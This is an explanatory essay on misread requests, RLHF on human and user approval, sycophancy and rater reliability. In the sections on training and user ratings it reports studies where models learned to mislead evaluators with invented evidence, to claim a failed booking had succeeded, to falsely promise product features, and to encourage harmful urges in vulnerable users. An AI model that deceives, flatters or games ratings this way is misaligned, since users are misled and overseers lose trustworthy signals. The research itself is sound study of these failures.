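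Suppose an accountant at the end of a hard quarter asks an assistant to plan "a relaxing week in August". While typing, they picture the sea and empty days. If they thought longer, they would remember that empty days make them restless and that their best holidays have involved long walks. They also dislike crowds. The table shows how well three trips would suit them.

| Trip | In mind when asking | Endorsed on reflection | Content afterwards |
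|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet beach hotel, nothing planned | Yes | No, too idle | No, working again by Thursday |
| Walking between inns in the hills | No, it isn't the sea | Yes | No, it rains for six days |
| Large resort with a full programme | No | No, too crowded | Yes, they make friends there |

A different trip is right by each standard. If the accountant accepts the walking holiday, that is a false acceptance by the first standard, a correct one by the second, and a mistake by the third only because of the weather.

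The easiest standard to test fairly is what the person had in mind. Researchers can ask people to write it down before the system replies, and experiments with assigned goals use a version of this standard. It also protects people from a system that substitutes its own judgment for theirs. But it doesn't cover anything the person hadn't considered. If the accountant had pictured nothing, every trip that fitted the words of the request would be equally right, including one they would have turned down after a minute's thought.

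Reflection fills those gaps, but the result may depend on how the person reflects. If Slovic is right, someone who starts by thinking about cost may end up wanting a different holiday from someone who starts by thinking about sleep, and neither is the true answer. It is also dangerous for a system to act on its own judgment of what someone would want after reflection. An assistant that booked the hills because it expected the accountant to agree eventually would have ignored an explicit request for the beach, even if it was right about the accountant.

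Companies can most easily measure whether users are content afterwards, since users rate results and either come back or don't. This measure mixes the quality of the reading with luck, and it misses errors that nobody discovers. An analyst who wanted the shop's earnings per day, and received $2.00 instead of $1.50, may be content with that number for years. A system can also score well by changing what people want. The participants who argued for opinions they had never held would have counted as satisfied.

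A workable rule has to borrow from the first two. If the person had something in mind, a reading that contradicts it is wrong unless they knowingly change their mind. If they had nothing in mind, the reading is wrong if they would have rejected it after seeing the main alternatives and the relevant facts. This rule requires much less than ideal reflection, and it can be tested. A study could show some people the beach first and others the hills. If most choose the hills regardless of order, they had a preference that an AI would have missed by silently choosing the beach. If they mostly choose whichever they saw first, they had no real preference on that point, and it makes little sense to call their acceptance an error.

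The test works better for groups than for one person, who can see the options for the first time only once. Its result also depends a good deal on who decides which alternatives are the main ones. But it distinguishes two situations that look the same in a record of approvals. Some people had a preference and didn't notice that the reading went against it. Others formed a preference from the proposal, as they might from a good travel agent's suggestion, and lost nothing.

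### Requests that rest on a false belief

A system can interpret a request just as the person meant it and still produce a plan that doesn't suit them. Suppose the accountant asks for a week in a fishing village that they remember as peaceful, not knowing that it now holds a music festival every August. A system that books the village has understood the request. The accountant will approve the plan because it is what they asked for, and even a careful comparison of the plan with the request won't reveal the problem.

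False beliefs about the system cause similar problems. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays from the current account, emptying the account and triggering overdraft fees. The stated goal is met because the rent has been paid. They formally define a stated goal as *misaligned* if some sequence of actions would achieve it in the real situation without achieving everything the person wanted.

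Planning puzzles tested whether models could work out the missing part. In each puzzle, a simulated person had wrong beliefs about the starting situation. The models received the true situation, the person's mistaken version of it, and the plan the person expected. No model asked a question unless told to. Qwen3.5-27B, the better of the two models with nearly complete results, found 44 to 75% of the hidden goals when asked directly, depending on the type of puzzle. It named every hidden goal, with nothing extra, in 15 to 56% of the puzzles.

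Prompting the models to ask questions helped a lot in some types of puzzle. These were small models, and larger ones would probably do better. But the set-up also made the task easier, because a language model played the person and answered with full knowledge of the true goals. A real bank customer might answer every question about the rent correctly and never mention the credit card, since they assume the chatbot is already going to use it.

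The three standards can also give different results when a person holds a false belief. The village meets the first standard, because the accountant had that village in mind, but fails the second as soon as someone mentions the festival. It probably fails the third too, though only when it is too late to change the booking. So a system should do more than restate such requests. The accountant is likely to say yes to "A week in the village, from 10 to 17 August", whereas "the festival is on that week, with about 20,000 visitors" gives them the fact they were missing and lets them decide.

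## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

If a rater approves a wrong reading of a request, developers then train the model on that approval, which can affect its answers to many other people. The harm is usually limited to one piece of work when a user makes the same mistake.

Suppose raters tend to approve answers that come with a tidy explanation, including some wrong ones. Training on their choices then makes tidy explanations more common in both right and wrong answers. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of misleading anyone.

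Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for an idealised version of this training. After training, an answer's share of the model's output is proportional to

old share × *e*^(*βr*)

where *r* is the reward model's score and *β* measures how hard the training pushes. The table applies the formula, with *β* = 2, to an invented model that starts with 70% right answers. Right answers score 1 and clumsy wrong answers score 0. People accept 90% of the convincing wrong answers and 12% of the clumsy ones.

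| | Before training | After, if convincing wrong answers score 1 | After, if they score 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| Clumsy wrong answers | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accept | 38% | 73% | 83% |

If convincing wrong answers score the same as right ones, the model makes half as many mistakes, but people still accept 113 wrong answers out of 1,000, compared with 114 before. If convincing wrong answers score slightly higher, the model gets no more answers right than before, and people accept 248 wrong ones.

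Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a fault more common if answers with the fault score higher on average than answers without it. The effect of heavier training is harder to predict because a few answers with very high scores can dominate it.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

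In one task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

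The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A program counted as right only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

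| Training | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their error rate in that case rose much more than their approval rate, which implies that they rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

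The figures for wrong answers cover only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had just two options, so the model picked the same wrong answer both times, and the arguments alone must have raised acceptance by about 24 points.

Before training, the model often argued badly for wrong answers, for example by defending one option and then switching to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. In one case it invented a passage of statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

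The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the evaluator's first test, but some from after training passed all three to five tests. One of these passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote for the same problem before training.

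Careless evaluators don't explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models gave more right answers and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect rewards were the cause.

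### Problems with the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its pattern on the question task, where reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

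The training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones. It classified 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument. Because the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, arguing more persuasively was about the only way to raise the score.

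They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it explain its reasoning before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs suggests this claim is too strong. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. So the newer model or the reasoning step must explain part of the change. They were short of computing time and didn't test the two separately.

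They tested only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators, so they can't say whether the corrected training made wrong answers more convincing. The 28% of answers that the corrected model still got wrong could be easier or harder to catch than the original model's mistakes. Accuracy and false acceptance can rise together, as the first table shows.

In reply, Wen and colleagues said that cutting text is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. Many raters do have limited time, but the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as standard practice.

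The human results are still good evidence about the models people judged. They show that training can produce arguments that lead even motivated evaluators with the passage in front of them to accept more wrong answers. They don't show whether ordinary RLHF does this, or by how much, so they don't justify treating the 24-point rise as typical.

The programming result has held up better, because its reward came from running the programs, not from a reward model that lacked the passage. But about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model. The result also comes from ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

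The flaw in the question task may be fairly realistic for vague requests, because neither the rater nor the model has been told which average the analyst wanted, and a longer text limit wouldn't supply that information. A reward model trained on such ratings can still learn which answers look complete and confident. The comparison is limited because models can correctly guess most missing details from context and can ask about the rest, which the model in the experiment couldn't do.

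Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, but no such check can show which average the analyst meant.

### Training on users' own ratings

Users know better than raters what they meant, so their ratings could in principle teach a model to read requests better. An analyst who wanted the shop's earnings has a reason to give the answer "$2.00" a low rating, if they notice the mistake. But users mostly rate an answer on what they can see and how it makes them feel.

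In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on user approval, measured by the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave each user one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed in how much weight the hearts had in training.

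With a small weight, hearts rose by 9.7%, but scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4%. With a larger weight, hearts rose by 28% and the scores fell by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful but also began saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn. Users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so training taught the chatbot to say goodbye as well as to be pleasant.

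Developers can notice and correct unnecessary goodbyes, but a subtle misreading in a cheerful reply would be much harder to spot. The hearts wouldn't help them find it, since the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many questions. These were mostly offers of further help, such as "What else do you need?", so the study doesn't show a decline in clarifying questions. But a reward for pleasant endings could plausibly discourage clarifying questions too, because they also keep the conversation going.

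*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports worse behaviour in simulations. (Carroll also worked on the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment.) A small model was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from AI models playing users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave the model poor ratings when it reported the error. During training, it began to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they should travel at all.

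In another setting, users asked for support with harmful urges, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model came to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could identify them by hints in their background, such as signs that they were easily persuaded. An average over all users would barely reveal this. The trained models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests, and using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

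The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and the ratings came from AI models, so these results don't show how often such behaviour would arise with real users. The booking example is still instructive, because gullibility is not why the user is unaware of the error. When an AI silently chooses one reading of a vague request, that choice is hidden in much the same way. If users rate a confident answer higher than one that raises an awkward question, training on those ratings will favour making the choice silently.

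Shapira and colleagues suspect that training on ratings from the people who wrote the requests produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer answers that share it. They haven't tested this. Even if they are right about factual errors, the opposite could be true of misreadings, because the person who wrote the request has the best chance of noticing them.

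### Ratings given before the consequences

Most ratings come right after an answer, before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delaying the rating helps. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could learn about products only by asking the chatbot. For example, a shopper might need an 8K television when none of the three on offer was 8K.

An AI model played shoppers and rated a chatbot's advice. When it gave the ratings immediately, training the chatbot on those ratings raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. One trained chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. The shopper was pleased at first, but not after the television arrived.

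In the alternative method, called *hindsight simulation*, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. For example, it sees that the television lacks the required resolution. The chatbot then can't get a higher rating by raising false hopes, because its words don't change what the simulation shows. Chatbots trained this way were more likely to say that no product was suitable.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person received a requirement, consulted the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

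| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that failed the requirement counted as −1 and buying nothing as 0, so people with the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. Yet their first ratings were no lower than the other group's and had no detectable relation to how good their decisions were, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

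The first chatbot misled people with false claims about products, but an AI that misreads a request can still make only true statements. The shoppers also had an exact requirement, and a single fact settled whether the product met it. Hindsight helps in cases like that, but it would do little for the analyst, who may never discover that $2.00 was the wrong average. A simulation would reveal the error only if it included someone using the figure to forecast the shop's income and finding that the forecast was too high.

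### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published tests for it that researchers still use. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In another, the user expresses doubt about the model's answer and asks whether it is sure, without giving a reason.

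Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in preference data released by Anthropic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that training towards a reward model based on such data sometimes made answers less truthful.

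But reward models don't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user suggested something false, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions, and correction scored higher for the rest.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The more answers it wrote, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on the large minority of questions where the reward favoured agreement, and the less often on the rest. In this experiment, a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

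OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

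The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of positive signals from users. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

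The trial failed because it measured thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A model that has learned to win these ratings can get more of them without giving better answers.

### What agreement does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when people describe their own behaviour. Across 11 models, AI responses endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than human responses did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where people had asked whether they were in the wrong and the community had decided they were.

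In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a model that took their side or one that didn't. People whose model took their side were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often described such models as "objective" or "fair".

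Unusually, the participants in this experiment had a personal stake in the question. But the experiment concerns moral support, and the comparison model disapproved of the user's behaviour, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral responses as approval. If the same is true of requests, people may think a system endorses a doubtful assumption when it doesn't mention it.

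The 11 models were from the GPT-4o generation, and later ones may behave differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested how small open models responded to objections given without a reason, using questions they reliably answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answer 38.6% of the time, more than three times as often as Mistral-7B (10.7%). Both models are far weaker than current commercial ones.

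*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of pushback depends on whether a model can finish its reasoning. If it can't, caving in and correcting a mistake seem to come from the same tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough room to reason, models correct themselves more than they cave in. Tests that force short replies may therefore exaggerate the harm from pushback.

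A model can also disagree so gently that the user misses it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models responded to false claims ambiguously, with indirect corrections surrounded by affirming phrases. How a model structured and phrased its correction was related to how well it changed people's beliefs. If a database assistant calls the analyst's request a great question, gives $2.00, and mentions at the end that other averages exist, it has technically disclosed its choice, but the analyst may not notice.

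### Sycophancy in a clarification loop

Sycophancy could distort a clarification loop when the system proposes a reading and again when the user objects to it.

Suppose the analyst mentions hoping to show that the shop is doing well. An assistant that tends to give pleasing answers may then report $2.00 instead of $1.50. Each figure is correct under one reading of the request, so the assistant can please the analyst without saying anything false. Tests that count agreement with false claims would miss this, and the analyst probably would too, since $2.00 is the number they were hoping for.

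The proposal might instead be right, and the user might reject it by mistake. In the earlier calculation based on the programmers' figures, 68% of the readings that users rejected were right. If the system switched after every bare objection, it would usually abandon the right reading.

But giving way to a user isn't always sycophantic, because people have an authority over their own wishes that they don't have over facts. If the analyst replies "I meant what the shop earns", the assistant should change its reading at once. If the analyst only asks whether the assistant is sure, the assistant has learned very little. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves, which fits this distinction. A user's statement of what they meant deserves much more weight than a vague expression of doubt.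 After a vague objection, the assistant could show how the two averages differ and let the analyst choose.

No published study appears to have measured either distortion inside a clarification loop. The closest work is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), which treats sycophancy as a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model assumes they intend. The researchers asked models to state their assumptions about the user. They also found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to these assumptions, and reduced sycophancy by adjusting those patterns. In a user study, people expected different things from an AI than from a human when asking the same question, which may help explain why models assume the wrong things. The researchers didn't study exchanges in which someone accepts or rejects a proposed reading.

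Researchers could test both distortions by adapting Xu and colleagues' matched requests, each of which has two known readings. They would give a user one reading as the goal and have the user hint at hoping for the answer that the other reading produces. To measure the first distortion, they would compare how often the system proposed that other reading with and without the hint. To measure the second, they would have the user object to a correct proposal, sometimes giving a reason and sometimes not, and count how often the system dropped the proposal. Comparing models from before and after training on human approval would show whether the training was responsible.

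## How reliable are the human judgements that models are trained on?

Developers often treat raters' mistakes as noise that will average out over thousands of ratings. Whether it does depends on why raters disagree. Suppose several raters compare two answers to the rental request, one giving $2.00 and the other $1.50, and they split. Their disagreement could have at least three causes:

- *Slips*: some raters meant to choose one answer and picked the other, through haste or a misread digit.
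- *Real differences*: some raters thought the analyst was asking about a typical film, and others about the shop's earnings. Nobody was careless.
- *Framing effects*: some raters would have chosen differently if the developer had worded the question another way or put the answers in a different order.

The table uses invented numbers to show how well a majority vote deals with each cause. For slips, each rater independently picks the worse answer 20% of the time. For real differences, 60% of people want one answer and 40% want the other. For framing effects, a leading question makes 60% of raters pick the worse answer.

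| Raters per pair | Slips: wrong labels | Real differences: people who don't get the answer they want | Framing effects: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 46% | 68% |
| Very many | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Adding more raters corrects for careless mistakes. It doesn't help the 40% who want the other answer, because a single label can't suit both groups. If the question is leading, adding raters makes the wrong label more certain. A developer can cancel some framing effects, for example by reversing the order of the answers for half the raters, but has to suspect them first.

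Majority opinion can also affect which AI judges developers accept. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters, and simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different views. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

### How often raters agree

Published datasets usually give one combined label per pair of replies, which hides any disagreement between raters. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two such datasets. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies, unless all the preferences were slight. By this measure, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people rated each pair, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

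The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to find the causes, which could overlap. Length was the most common cause, at 38 to 44% depending on the dataset. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14 to 24%. In 20 to 22%, the request was vague and the two replies answered different valid readings of it. For example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One reply was a self-introduction as a robust and scalable server, and the other was a command prompt awaiting input. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

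Newer datasets appear much more consistent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs, each rated by three to five people, but Nvidia, which produced the dataset, reached that figure partly by discarding disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the agreement at each stage of a similar process. Raters scored each pair from −3 (first reply much better) to 3 (second reply much better), and kappa for the raw scores was 0.49. The researchers then kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping pairs whose average score rounded to zero raised it to 0.88.

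Such filtering makes sense if the outlying scores are slips, but raters may also disagree because a request has two readings, and the filter doesn't separate the two cases. It will tend to remove the examples a reward model would need to learn that a request is ambiguous. Removing unreliable raters carries a similar risk. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after quality checks that included removing people who consistently disagreed with others. Presumably some of these people were careless, but others may have had unusual tastes.

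Filtered data can also mislead later researchers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) looked at HelpSteer3 pairs where all raters but one favoured the same reply, and checked whether the remaining rater agreed. That rater did so 96% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The paper warns that this isn't universal agreement. Nvidia's filter guarantees the 100% figure. If two raters average more than 1.5, at least one of them gave a score of 2 or 3. A third rater who favoured the other reply would be at least three points away from that score, so Nvidia would already have dropped the pair.

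Raters agree much less in other recent studies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two raters agreed 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive. Strict measures can exaggerate disagreement, though. When people compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but favoured opposite ideas in 10% of cases. When their verdicts differed, usually one of them had called it a tie.

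People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time where they had found one reply much better, and 59% where they had found it slightly better. Some of the other 24 cases may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. The sample is tiny, but because people were judging replies to their own requests, the changes can't come from misjudging what a stranger wanted.

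### What sways a rater

A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either with authority or as if unsure of the subject. Online workers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. Separate groups rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive.

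Factual errors also lowered the overall scores far less than refusals to answer did. A refusal is easy to see, but finding a factual error takes work. Misreadings are probably even harder for raters to penalise, because fact-checking can't reveal them.

Other features of style may matter less than people often assume. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that raters had a modest bias towards longer replies, and that politeness and emotional tone had little influence on their own. Reward models can also introduce biases that their raters didn't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example where most people preferred a reply with specific technical details, but a preference model chose a vague one that listed broad topics.

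The wording of a question can change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short clips of a vehicle that earned and lost points on a grid. The vehicle might earn more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so there were two sensible ways to judge them. Changing only the wording of the question shifted people towards one or the other, but the effect was significant in only some of the tests. Training people to judge in a particular way worked more reliably, though it didn't always carry over to a new task.

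Chat datasets show signs of similar effects. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters favoured the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second reply may have been fresher in raters' minds, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Raters also could not rate two valid replies as equally good. Wang and colleagues left out that option to stop raters from avoiding a choice, so a rater who saw two reasonable readings of a request still had to pick one reply.

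### Swapping raters' choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments with swapped photographs to ratings of AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset. After about half of the choices, Wu used a new page to show participants the reply they had chosen and ask for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu instead showed the rejected reply as if it were the participant's choice.

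Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant chose a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as accurate.

But participants didn't necessarily adopt the replies they were defending. Only 21% of the reasons drew on the swapped reply. Another 35% matched the reply the person had originally chosen, as if they had written from memory without taking in the text on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Across the whole study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who hadn't objected to any of them at the time.

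The page showed the swapped reply without the alternative beside it, whereas many professional rating tools keep both in view. The study also asked for written reasons, which ordinary rating often doesn't require, and having to give them could make people more or less likely to notice the swap. The study is small, and one researcher carried it out, using AI models to classify the reasons.

The 91% figure is evidence that asking raters to confirm or explain their recorded choices won't catch many wrong records. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because someone can have a sound preference and still miss a web page misreporting it a moment later. Participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels is a more useful measure of how reliable the choices themselves are. They agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with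 its raters about 63% of the time.

Wu also tested 15 AI models that developers might use in place of human raters. Each model chose one reply from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other reply. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33%.

The models could reread the reasons they had given, and some seem to have relied on them. When they had given only a choice without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the statement almost every time.

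Nearly all the models changed their choices under pressure. Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of cases, excluding two models because of a coding error. Many of the pairs were probably close enough that switching wasn't clearly wrong, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are weak by current standards. An AI judge working through a dataset normally has nobody arguing with it, so the result matters more where the conversation under review reveals which answer the user was hoping for.

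### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the HH-RLHF labels and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger. Developers usually test a reward model by how often it scores the preferred reply higher. On that measure, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

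The standard formula for reward models explains why the two measures differ. If 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the score gap that predicts this is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If a random 20% of labels are reversed, 68% of all labels still favour A (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the gap shrinks to ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The gap nearly halves, but A still scores higher. Random errors mostly shrink the gap without changing the ranking, so a halved signal is less alarming than it sounds.

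Wrong labels still do some damage, because a weaker signal is easier to lose among the chance patterns of a limited dataset. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels were wrong, the less the picks improved on a random choice. But every reward model, even the one trained on purely random labels, gave its own picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, so a developer can't treat rising scores as a sign of progress.

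Errors on close calls did more harm than random errors. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. The smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs when Wu reversed the closest pairs, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs and 20% for random errors.

Part of the reason is that training adjusts a reward model in proportion to how unexpected a label is. If the model already scores the preferred reply three points higher, it predicts that label with 95% confidence, and the adjustment has a relative size of 0.05. If the two replies score the same, the size is 0.5. A correctly labelled clear pair therefore soon has little effect, and the model learns finer distinctions mainly from close pairs. There are probably also fewer correct examples of any particular fine distinction to outweigh the wrong ones. But this can't be the whole explanation,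 because a clear pair with the wrong label causes an even larger adjustment (0.95) in the wrong direction. Wu's experiment doesn't show why wrong labels on clear pairs did less harm, and the pattern comes from two small models and one dataset.

People tend to make mistakes on close calls too. The participants who judged their own requests twice were less consistent when their preference was slight. In *CLARIFY* (2025), people who compared clips from simulated control tasks became less accurate as the clips got closer in quality. Choosing between a right reading of a request and a subtly wrong one will often be a close call for a rater.

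### Rating a question without seeing what follows

The usual way of collecting ratings may also teach models not to ask what a vague request means. Raters usually compare single replies, and a clarifying question looks like a delay next to a confident guess that seems to finish the job. Raters never see the benefit of the question, because it comes a turn later, after the user has replied.

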